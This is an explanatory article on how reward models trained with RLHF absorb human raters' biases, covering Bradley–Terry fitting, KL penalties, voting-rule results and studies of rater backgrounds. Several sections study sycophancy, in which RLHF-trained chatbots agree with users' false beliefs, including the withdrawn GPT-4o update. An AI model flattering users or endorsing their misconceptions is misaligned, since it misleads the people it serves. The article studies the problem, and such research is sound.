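# How reward models inherit the biases of their human raters

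## How a reward model is learned from human raters

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people would tend to choose. Developers train it on records of human choices, then use its scores to train a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to problems that are hard to specify. For example, nobody has a formula for a tactful reply, but most people can read two replies and pick the more tactful one. The people who make these choices are mostly paid contractors, whom papers call annotators, labellers or raters.

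A label usually records a rater's choice but not the reason for it, so a tendency in the raters' choices can carry over into the reward model's scores. If that tendency is unrelated to the quality the raters were told to judge, the reward model has inherited a bias.

### From one choice to a trained chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the usual reference design. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. It hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then compared the tuned model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these comparisons.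 The last stage, reinforcement learning, used another 31,000 prompts but no human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs in place of the raters.

Lambert illustrates style with a prompt from a user who has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. One response bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other is warmer and acknowledges the stress before suggesting a single run-through. A rater reads both and picks the warmer one. The prompt, the two responses and the record of the choice make up one preference pair.

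Much of the rater's judgment is lost at this stage. Some raters mark how strongly they prefer a response, but Lambert notes that even when early work used an eight-point scale, the developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. The label also records only which response the rater preferred, so a pair of excellent responses can get the same label as a pair of wrong ones.

InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which is quicker than judging pairs one by one. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but they all come from one person looking at one prompt, so a large set of preference pairs can contain far fewer independent judgements. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same ranking were so strongly correlated that shuffling them into the data as separate examples made the reward model overfit (it memorised its examples and predicted new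 ones worse). They therefore kept all the pairs from a ranking together in a single training step.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To build the reward model, OpenAI took the tuned language model, removed the final layer that predicts words, and had the network output one number instead. Reward models were still built this way in 2025. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which presented a collection of human preference data along with reward models, describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a small added layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a score.

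Raters supply choices and the network outputs scores, so training needs a rule that connects them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It holds that the chance of choosing one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt $x$, responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and scores $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

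Suppose the warm reply scores 1.4 and the blunt one 0.4. The gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose the warm reply 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 101.4 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. A single score therefore has meaning only relative to a zero point, which OpenAI set by shifting the scores until the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero.

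Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the quantity to be minimised (the loss) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the choice the rater actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses the warm reply and 1.31 if the rater chooses the blunt one. Training on each pair pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The size of the push equals the probability the model had assigned to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 if the rater chooses the warm reply and 0.73 if the rater chooses the blunt one. The surprising label therefore has nearly three times the effect of the expected one. Over many labels, the pushes cancel once the predicted probabilities match how often raters choose each response, whatever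 led them to choose it, which is roughly why fitting does not remove a bias.

### The policy and the KL penalty

The policy is the model that learns to produce high-scoring responses, and it starts as a copy of the tuned language model. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. After enough repetitions, the policy may drift into kinds of text that no rater compared, where the reward model's scores are largely unreliable.

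Developers restrain the drift with a KL penalty, a cost that keeps the policy close to its starting point. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The policy $\pi$ is trained to maximise, on average,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, say, a response that the policy has made ten times likelier than it was at the start costs 0.23 points of reward. If the reward model scores that response a full point above the alternatives, the change still pays. The penalty is indifferent to what kind of change it taxes: a shift towards accuracy and a shift towards padding cost the same if they move the probabilities equally far.

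Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in a wider sense.

### Error, disagreement, bias and prejudice

Any two of the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73% of the time. Raters can disagree for several reasons, and the right response depends on the reason, so the other 27% shouldn't be treated as a measure of how bad the labels are.

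Disagreement between raters can be random error. A rater misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button, and would choose differently on a second look. Something similar happens when a rater has no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of generic greetings, which raters must judge even though they contain nothing to have a view about. Truly random errors have no consistent direction, so collecting more labels averages them out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that disagreement is mainly of this harmless kind when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers, though these conditions are demanding.

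Honest disagreement differs from error because each rater would give the same answer if asked again. When asked for the more "helpful" reply to the panicking presenter, one rater takes the word to mean emotionally supportive and picks the warm response, while another takes it to mean actionable and picks the blunt one. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish raters who read the question differently, as these two do, from raters who read it the same way but hold different values. Clearer instructions might resolve differences in reading but not differences in values, which more labels would only measure more precisely.

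Raters can also be biased relative to the stated instructions. Suppose they are told to choose the more accurate answer but keep choosing a long answer that contains a mistake over a short one that doesn't. Length is then a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the raters' choices but isn't what they were told to judge. Unlike random error, this bias shifts choices in a consistent direction. Unlike honest disagreement, it may not cause any disagreement, since raters who all favour longer answers will agree with each other. High agreement therefore suggests that there is little random error, but it is weak evidence against bias. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out raters, only slightly below the 72.4% for raters in the training groups. The reward models had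 therefore learned something that the raters had in common, but the test doesn't show whether it was good judgement or a shared weakness.

Prejudice is a tendency to favor or disfavor people because of who they are. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reprints an example from BBQ, a set of questions that researchers use to test models for stereotypes. A Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, the Christian man confesses to the police, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. A rater who prefers the answer "The Muslim" has let a stereotype override the text. Without the confession, the right answer would be that nobody can tell, and preferring "The Muslim" would still be prejudiced. Prejudice often violates the rating instructions too, but not always. Raters told only to "pick the better story" could mark down stories about a certain group without violating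 that instruction.

The bombing item has an answer key, which makes it easy to judge. Elle also tested reward models on opinion-survey questions, and stresses that those have no correct answers. We can still measure whose opinions a reward model's scores resemble, but to call the resemblance a bias, we have to say what it should have been, perhaps an even match to all groups or the distribution of views in the whole population.

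Written instructions are also a standard for judging labels, and they can change. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness while it collected InstructGPT's training labels, then asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asked for something dangerous and a rater picked the response that fully complied, the label would be good by the training standard but bad by the evaluation standard. A reward model fitted to thousands of such labels would look biased in the evaluation even though no rater had made a mistake. A claim that labels are biased therefore needs to name the standard used to judge them.

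### Human labels in 2025 and 2026

Human choices are no longer the only source of training rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives to RLHF. In one, a language model judges the responses instead of a human rater. In the other, a program checks the result, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Rewards from a program avoid raters' tastes, but they cover only tasks with a checkable result, and a correct final answer can still come from bad reasoning. Labels from a model are cheap and plentiful, but they reflect that model's blind spots. They also make it harder to trace a bias in a reward model trained on them, since the bias may not have come from a human rater.

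Research systems now mix these kinds of signal freely. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) had several frontier models score each response against a list of criteria, then trained a reward model on the median scores. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) combines all three kinds to train a model that writes marking schemes for research reports. Only one part of the reward rests directly on human comparisons, and a scheme earns it by ranking the report that human raters preferred above the one they rejected. The scheme also loses a point if its format is invalid and gets a quality score from an AI judge.

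The companies behind the best-known chatbots publish less, but what they do publish shows that they still use human judgement. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It also describes post-training as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a written statement of principles. According to Lambert, in the original version of that approach a language model compared pairs of responses using such principles and wrote the preference labels itself. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), also for Opus 5, lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, and adds that chats may enter training when users press the feedback buttons or otherwise opt in. It doesn't say how much of the preference data was labelled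 by humans and how much by machines, so the present balance at Anthropic is not publicly known.

OpenAI gave its fullest account of this process after it released and then withdrew an April 2025 update that had made GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, in a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, that OpenAI tunes the model on ideal responses from humans or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that the change weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents such clicks as a regular way of teaching models to apply OpenAI's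 written principles. The users who click are in effect raters too, but nobody has screened or instructed them, so there is no stated standard by which to call their clicks biased. By September 2026 OpenAI was attributing the better alignment of its GPT‑6 Astra partly to "grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean grading by a human, a model or a program.

Lambert thinks the trade-off is real and that people will stay involved. He advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, expects larger operations to add human labels eventually, and reports that companies often regard their human data as a major competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and model-written labels the reverse. That seems plausible as a comparison, since one model's quirks run through every label it writes, but human labels are still biased. Lambert himself warns,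 in his chapter on preference data, that people's preference for length, formatting and agreeable answers passes easily into the finished model.

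## Why a reward fitted to biased choices keeps the bias

Training adjusts a reward model's scores until the choice rates it predicts match the rates at which raters choose. This match is most of the proof that the reward keeps whatever bias the raters have, and a few lines of algebra complete it. The result holds exactly only under idealised conditions, and the stronger theorems that build on it add further conditions.

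### The fitted gap equals the raters' log-odds

The algebra is easier in log-odds. If raters choose a response with probability $p$, the log-odds are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. This is 0 when $p$ is 50%, 0.41 when it is 60%, and 1 when it is 73%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the first response's score minus the second's.

Suppose that every rater's log-odds have two parts. The first is the difference in quality, $q$, which the instructions asked for. The second is a tilt of strength $b$ towards some other feature $\phi$, such as length:

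$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = \left[q(y_1)-q(y_2)\right] + b\left[\phi(y_1)-\phi(y_2)\right]$$

Which reward has the lowest loss? Take one pair with a true choice rate of $p$, and let $\hat p$ be the rate that the reward model predicts. The average loss on that pair is $-p\log\hat p-(1-p)\log(1-\hat p)$. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, split this quantity into two terms. One is the entropy of the choices, which is unpredictability that no reward can remove. The other is the KL divergence between the true and predicted rates, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when $\hat p = p$ on every pair, and only one gap in scores produces a given rate. The fitted reward must be

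$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,\phi(x,y) + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that drops out of every comparison. The tilt comes through at full strength. A reward equal to $q$ alone would have a higher loss, because it would predict choices that the raters don't make.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is longer, and raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. Their log-odds of choosing it are $\log 1.5$, or about 0.405. An estimate from 100 labels has a standard error of about 0.20, so the preference is barely distinguishable from chance. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.02. The estimate is ten times more precise, but it converges on 0.405 instead of the correct value, 0.

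The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward function that can give any response any score. Real reward models meet neither assumption. They are networks trained on a limited number of pairs, and they extrapolate to the rest from features that responses share. This could weaken a bias if the network detects the feature behind it poorly, or extend the bias to responses that no rater compared. The network also starts with value leanings from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on two different base models kept different leanings even after identical preference training.

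### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Raters also differ from one another, often harmlessly. Suppose the better of two responses has an advantage of 1 in log-odds, but half the raters overrate it by 1 and the other half underrate it by 1. The first half choose it 88% of the time and the second half 50%. The pooled rate is 69%, which gives a fitted gap of 0.80. Because the errors are equal and opposite, the better response still scores higher, but by less than it should. If the two responses were equally good, errors like these would produce a pooled rate of exactly 50% and no gap.

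*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that the learned reward ranks responses by their true average value if the errors average zero, are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response. Some unusual distributions are exceptions.

The requirement of a single distribution is probably not met in practice, since raters' errors will vary more on a long technical answer than on a greeting. A simulation in the same paper shows what can go wrong. Each option is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every rater values an option at exactly its number. From 0.8 up, half the raters value it at twice its number and the other half at zero. Option 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, and the errors average zero. But across all comparisons it wins only 50% of the time, while option 0.7, which every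 rater values at 0.7, wins 80%. The learned scores followed these win rates rather than the average values.

Rater errors that share a direction don't cancel out, however many raters there are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), who suspect that strain on raters while they work causes such errors, give an illustrative example in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If a fifth of the labels come from conditions that raise the choice rate for some kind of response by 15 percentage points, the rate across all labels rises by 3 points. A shift from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the reward gap, regardless of the number of labels.

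Raters can share a bias without influencing one another. If they have never met but all happen to favour longer answers, their choices are independent and the average is still biased. Correlation between raters' judgements is a separate problem, because it reduces how much information the labels contain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of teammates. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of raters by $1+(200-1)\times 0.1$, or 20.9, so the thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the shift in the average, but anyone who treats the raters as independent will be far too confident about the size of that shift. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among real RLHF raters, so the figure of 48 is only an illustration.

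### Raters who lean in opposite directions

The derivation gave every rater the same tilt. Now suppose that two responses are equally good by the stated standard, that 70% of raters lean towards the first by 1 in log-odds, and that the other 30% lean towards the second by 1. The majority choose the first response 73.1% of the time and the minority 26.9%, so the pooled rate is

$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.269 = 0.592$$

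The reward model fits this 59% with a gap of $\log(0.592/0.408)$, or about 0.37, in the majority's favour. No rater has this gap, which comes from combining two groups, but the reward model stores it in the same form as a mild preference that everybody shares.

The fitted reward also only partly reflects how strongly raters prefer a response. If minority raters lean by 3 instead of 1, they choose the first response only 5% of the time. The pooled rate falls to 52.6% and the reward gap to 0.10. The average lean across raters is now $0.7\times 1 - 0.3\times 3 = -0.2$, against the first response, but the reward still favours it. Even if the minority never chose the first response, the pooled rate would be 51%.

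Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week, or how the rater reads the instructions. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants that learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, and most say no. The chatbot learns to leave the information out, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who needed the money.

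We can put numbers on this. Suppose 80% of the customers are from high-income families and each loses 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while each low-income customer gains 20. Showing the information is worth 3.2 units on average, but if people choose by their own interest, 80% of them choose against it. Now change the low-income gain from 20 to 2. The average value becomes −0.4, so leaving the information out is right after all, and yet every comparison comes out exactly as before. This is the intuition behind one of the paper's impossibility results: no learning method can always recover the ranking by average value, even from unlimited comparisons, because a comparison records which response a person prefers and not by how much. (If people choose probabilistically, as in the 70/30 example, their inconsistency does reveal something about strength, but pooling the labels without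 rater identities blurs even that.)

So what does the fitted reward rank by, if not average value? Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it follows the Borda count, a voting rule. The Borda count of a response $a$, among a set of responses $\mathcal{A}$, is the average probability that raters choose it over a member of the set:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

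One response gets a higher learned score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. With only two responses, this is the same as majority rule, but with three, the response that most raters prefer can score lower. Suppose 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Response A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Response B wins 40% against A and all of them against C, for an average of 70%. B therefore gets the higher score, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would score higher. A rater bias that appears only in comparisons with C can therefore determine whether A or B scores higher.

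The Borda count also rewards strategic voting. In the same example, the raters who like A best could put it on top by pretending to prefer C to B. It's unclear whether paid raters ever do this, but people who label outputs because they care about the result would have a motive.

Differences in raters' instructions can also be hidden context. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons where raters picked the more helpful response with others where they picked the less harmful one, but the reward model's input doesn't include which question the rater was answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of comparisons and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, and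 the one trained on harmlessness labels did so for under 4%. The model trained on both did so for 25%, which can happen even if no rater made a mistake.

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, an unrestricted reward function and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of responses. The last assumption is probably the furthest from practice, because developers compare whatever responses their current models write, and an uneven mix of pairs changes how much each comparison counts. The exact voting rule in a real system is therefore unknown. But a reward model that gives each response a single score still has to combine the groups' preferences somehow, so the general problem should remain even where the theorem doesn't apply.

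### How a small gap becomes a large change in behaviour

A gap of 0.4 sounds small. Its effect on a chatbot depends on how hard the developer trains against it. For a fixed reward, the policy that strikes the best balance between reward and KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Training multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The odds between any two responses therefore change by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their rewards.

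Suppose raters choose the longer of the two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the policy starts out writing each half the time. The reward gap is $\log 1.5$, so the trained policy's odds of writing the longer answer are $1.5^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the KL weight. With a weight of 1, the policy writes the longer answer 60% of the time, as often as raters choose it. With a weight of 0.5, it does so 69% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1 and the policy writes the longer answer 98% of the time, even though raters preferred the shorter one in 40% of comparisons.

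A KL weight of 0.1 is not extreme. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used 0.02 when they trained a small Llama model against a public reward model. The effect of the weight depends on the scale of the scores, though, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the weight. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies, and a test that counts correct rankings would miss the difference. At a weight of 0.02, the formula would turn a 60% preference into odds of more than 600 million to one. A 600-step run like theirs need not come near those odds, because the formula gives the endpoint of perfect optimisation. It is best read as showing the direction in which training pushes the policy.

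Some developers skip this stage and have the policy write $N$ responses, then keep the one with the highest score. The size of the gap doesn't matter in this case. If half of the policy's answers are long, and the long ones score even slightly higher, a short answer is kept only when all $N$ are short. With $N=6$, the chance of keeping a long answer is 98%.

These examples have only two kinds of answer, with a fixed score for each. Real responses vary, so what decides whether training makes an unwanted behaviour more common? Shapira and colleagues answer this for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $g$ be 1 if a response does this and 0 if it doesn't. At the optimum, the change in how often it happens is

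$$\frac{\text{Cov}\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

where both the covariance and $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$, refer to responses from the starting policy. (Their own $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one here.) Sycophancy becomes more common exactly when sycophantic responses tend to have a high $e^{r/\beta}$. If $p$ is the starting policy's rate of sycophancy, the change can also be written as

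$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over sycophantic and corrective responses. The same formula works for length: with $p$ at 0.5, $m_1$ at 57.7 and $m_0$ at 1, it gives a rise of 48 points, from 50% to 98%. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that a policy which practically never agrees with false beliefs has little for a biased reward to amplify.

When the KL penalty is strong, the condition for sycophancy to rise is simply that sycophantic responses have the higher average reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference in average reward equals raters' average log-odds of choosing a sycophantic response over a corrective one, so their preference carries over to the model's behaviour. Raters might favour sycophantic responses because agreement feels kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. The paper conjectures that the second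 cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the response. The thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI added to GPT‑4o's training were labels of this kind.

Suppose that four in five sycophantic responses beat a correction 75% of the time, but the remaining fifth are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Sycophantic responses then win 60% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are slightly negative, so very gentle training makes sycophancy rarer. Stronger training can reverse this effect, and with a KL weight of 1, the same scores raise sycophancy from 50% to about 71%.

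Rare high scores can also reverse the direction in which training shifts the policy. For example, a reward model might give every sycophantic response 1, the best 5% of corrective responses 3, and the other corrective responses 0. If the policy starts at 50% sycophancy, training with a weight of 1 raises that to 58%, but a weight of 0.5 reduces it to 26%, because the lower weight makes training concentrate more on the few best responses. A developer who finds a bias in the average reward therefore can't be sure which way strong optimisation will shift the policy.

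Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, which they acknowledge real systems lack. But they relax the assumption that raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. Without it, the average gap still favours sycophancy if the raters' tilt is large compared with the model's error in predicting their choices. For example, if all choice rates lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, a tilt of more than 0.22 in log-odds (a choice rate of about 56%) is enough. Smaller tilts might disappear or even change sign in the fitted reward.

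The theorem doesn't imply that training always makes chatbots more sycophantic. When the same researchers scored sycophantic and corrective answers with public reward models, the sycophantic answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting high-scoring answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

### Why choices alone can't separate values from errors

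In the example of the longer answer, both answers were equally good by assumption. A developer who has only the labels can't assume that. The labels determine only the sum of the quality difference and the tilt, 0.41, and many combinations give that sum. The longer answer may be better by 0.41, with unbiased raters. The answers may be equally good, with a tilt of 0.41. Or the longer answer may be worse by 0.41, with a tilt of 0.82. All three cases give a choice rate of 60%, so collecting more labels on this pair wouldn't distinguish them.

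Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees the actions and tries to work out both. The theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows perfectly how the person behaves.

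Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's choices favours the wrong explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three very simple accounts are that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, that they are perfectly rational and want exactly whatever they do, and that they want the opposite of whatever they do and always act against their wants. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any sensible account of what someone wants also gives an account of about the same length, in which every want is reversed.

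The paper argues that a sensible account has to be longer because human bias is full of detail. In one experiment it cites, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of those shoppers would need to separate the effect of the digits on each price from the shopper's preference. Under reasonable assumptions about the programming language, the bad explanations have low complexity, but the claim that sensible ones are more complex is a conjecture, which the paper supports with qualitative arguments.

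RLHF avoids the ambiguity by fixing the planner in advance. The Bradley–Terry model in effect treats people as noisily rational, meaning that their choices vary randomly around their true values, without systematic bias. Developers can partly test the model, because it requires the log-odds of choosing A over C to equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. But a bias towards longer answers that all raters share passes this test, because quality plus that bias is still a single score. Developers can use the test to detect when no single score fits the choices, but not to determine what a well-fitting score measures.

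The problem gets worse when a spurious cue is correlated with quality. Lamparth and colleagues note that preference data may not distinguish the two, whatever the sample size. If the longer answer in every training pair is also the more thorough one, a reward for length and a reward for thoroughness can fit the labels equally well. The two rewards assign clearly different scores only when the policy learns to write long, empty answers.

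Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge one another's motives and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. A developer also has to use something besides the raters' choices. For a mathematics problem, a developer can use an answer key to show that the longer answer is no more correct than the shorter one, so correctness can't explain a preference for the longer one. No such key exists for the warm and blunt replies to the panicking presenter, so someone has to decide how much warmth a good answer should have.

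## Who the raters are and how their background shapes their labels

When there is no answer key, raters label responses according to their own idea of a good one, so it matters who the raters are. For most reward models, outsiders can't find out. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, note that developers control who gives feedback but often don't document who those people are. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of how reward models treat African American speech, found little information about raters beyond partial documentation of public datasets, companies' technical reports and general surveys of crowd work.

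### Recruitment and screening

The best-documented rater pools belong to datasets that researchers built for public use. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares Anthropic's HH-RLHF with two newer datasets: PRISM, from a team led at Oxford, and the paper's own Community Alignment, from Meta. The averages per rater below are calculated from the paper's totals.

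| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Average per rater | Raters in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | None |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 473 (US and UK) |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 2,215 (US, France, Italy, Brazil and India) |

One rater's habits can therefore affect the labels far more in HH-RLHF than in the other two. The released HH-RLHF data don't show which rater made which choice, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether a few people supplied most of the labels.

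Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) hired participants for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, at £9 an hour. Outside the US and UK, Prolific's workforce is concentrated in Europe and North America, so the team ran 33 separate country studies with quotas for each world region. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the pool still leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English. They talked with chatbots about subjects of their choice and scored the responses on a slider. The team deliberately gave them no guidelines about what makes a response good, so when two raters disagreed, it can't have been because one of them failed to follow the guidelines.

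Meta hired its raters through a data-labelling platform and paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. It put all of them through a training phase, tested their attention and had people audit their written explanations. The balanced samples match on age, gender and ethnicity but not on education or region, so they aren't fully representative of the five countries' populations.

Screening also changes who is in the pool. OpenAI admitted only contractors who passed its test. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports that some builders of hate-speech datasets chose crowdworkers for their liberal politics. Even a quality check can filter out opinions. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) dropped 19 of 123 raters for working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Most were probably careless, but a very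 permissive rater could also give every conversation the same label.

### Beliefs and toxicity ratings

The clearest evidence that raters' beliefs shape their labels comes from ratings of social media posts, not from comparisons of chatbot responses. Sap and colleagues asked 641 American crowdworkers how offensive and racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five used African American English (a family of dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swearwords. The workers then answered questions about their own beliefs, including a standard scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

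Workers who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the belief score is associated with about a third of the variation in ratings (the correlation squared). Some of this is nearly built in, because one of the posts claims that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal, which is close to what the scale measures. A developer would still get different labels from a pool with many high-scoring raters than from a pool with few.

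Each of these correlations relates one characteristic to the ratings. Sap and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran but didn't hold the other characteristics fixed, so the separate effect of racist beliefs is unknown. Conservative politics had a correlation of −0.44 with the same racism ratings, and people who hold one set of views may often hold the other.

A second study was closer to ordinary dataset building, with 173 raters, 571 posts and six raters per post. This time, the researchers measured each belief with a single question, and their statistical model accounted for some raters giving higher scores in general. Raters with more racist beliefs again tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist. The coefficient was −0.19, which isn't directly comparable with the earlier correlation.

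### Prejudice, values and knowledge

Raters from different backgrounds can disagree without anyone being prejudiced, so it helps to look at what they disagreed about.

The dialect posts can test for prejudice because their content was harmless. One of them recommends cutting people off to save space for somebody who will benefit from you. Workers with higher racist-belief scores rated these posts as slightly more racist. Plausibly, they took the writer to be Black and judged the post more harshly for it, which would be prejudice. But the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for under 1% of the variation in ratings. In the second study, where some dialect posts also contained vulgar words, the link between racist beliefs and racism ratings wasn't significant, although conservative raters rated such posts as more racist and more offensive. Black and White workers in the first study also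 didn't differ reliably in how offensive they found the dialect. The evidence that raters penalise the dialect is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they disagree about anti-Black content, and hiring by race alone might not have removed the penalty.

Raters' values can lead them to prefer different responses even when no one is judging anybody's speech harshly. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One response hopes that the user's faith will bring them strength, and another says that healing takes time. A religious rater may prefer the first and a secular rater the second.

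Raters may also label the same conversation differently because they know different things. The DICES datasets contain conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) highlights a conversation in which the human suggests looking for the lynching tree and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the human returns. Sixteen of 23 Black raters called this unsafe, against nine of 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence made Black raters more alert to the reference. A rater who missed it, or for whom it had little weight, would see a pointless but friendly exchange.

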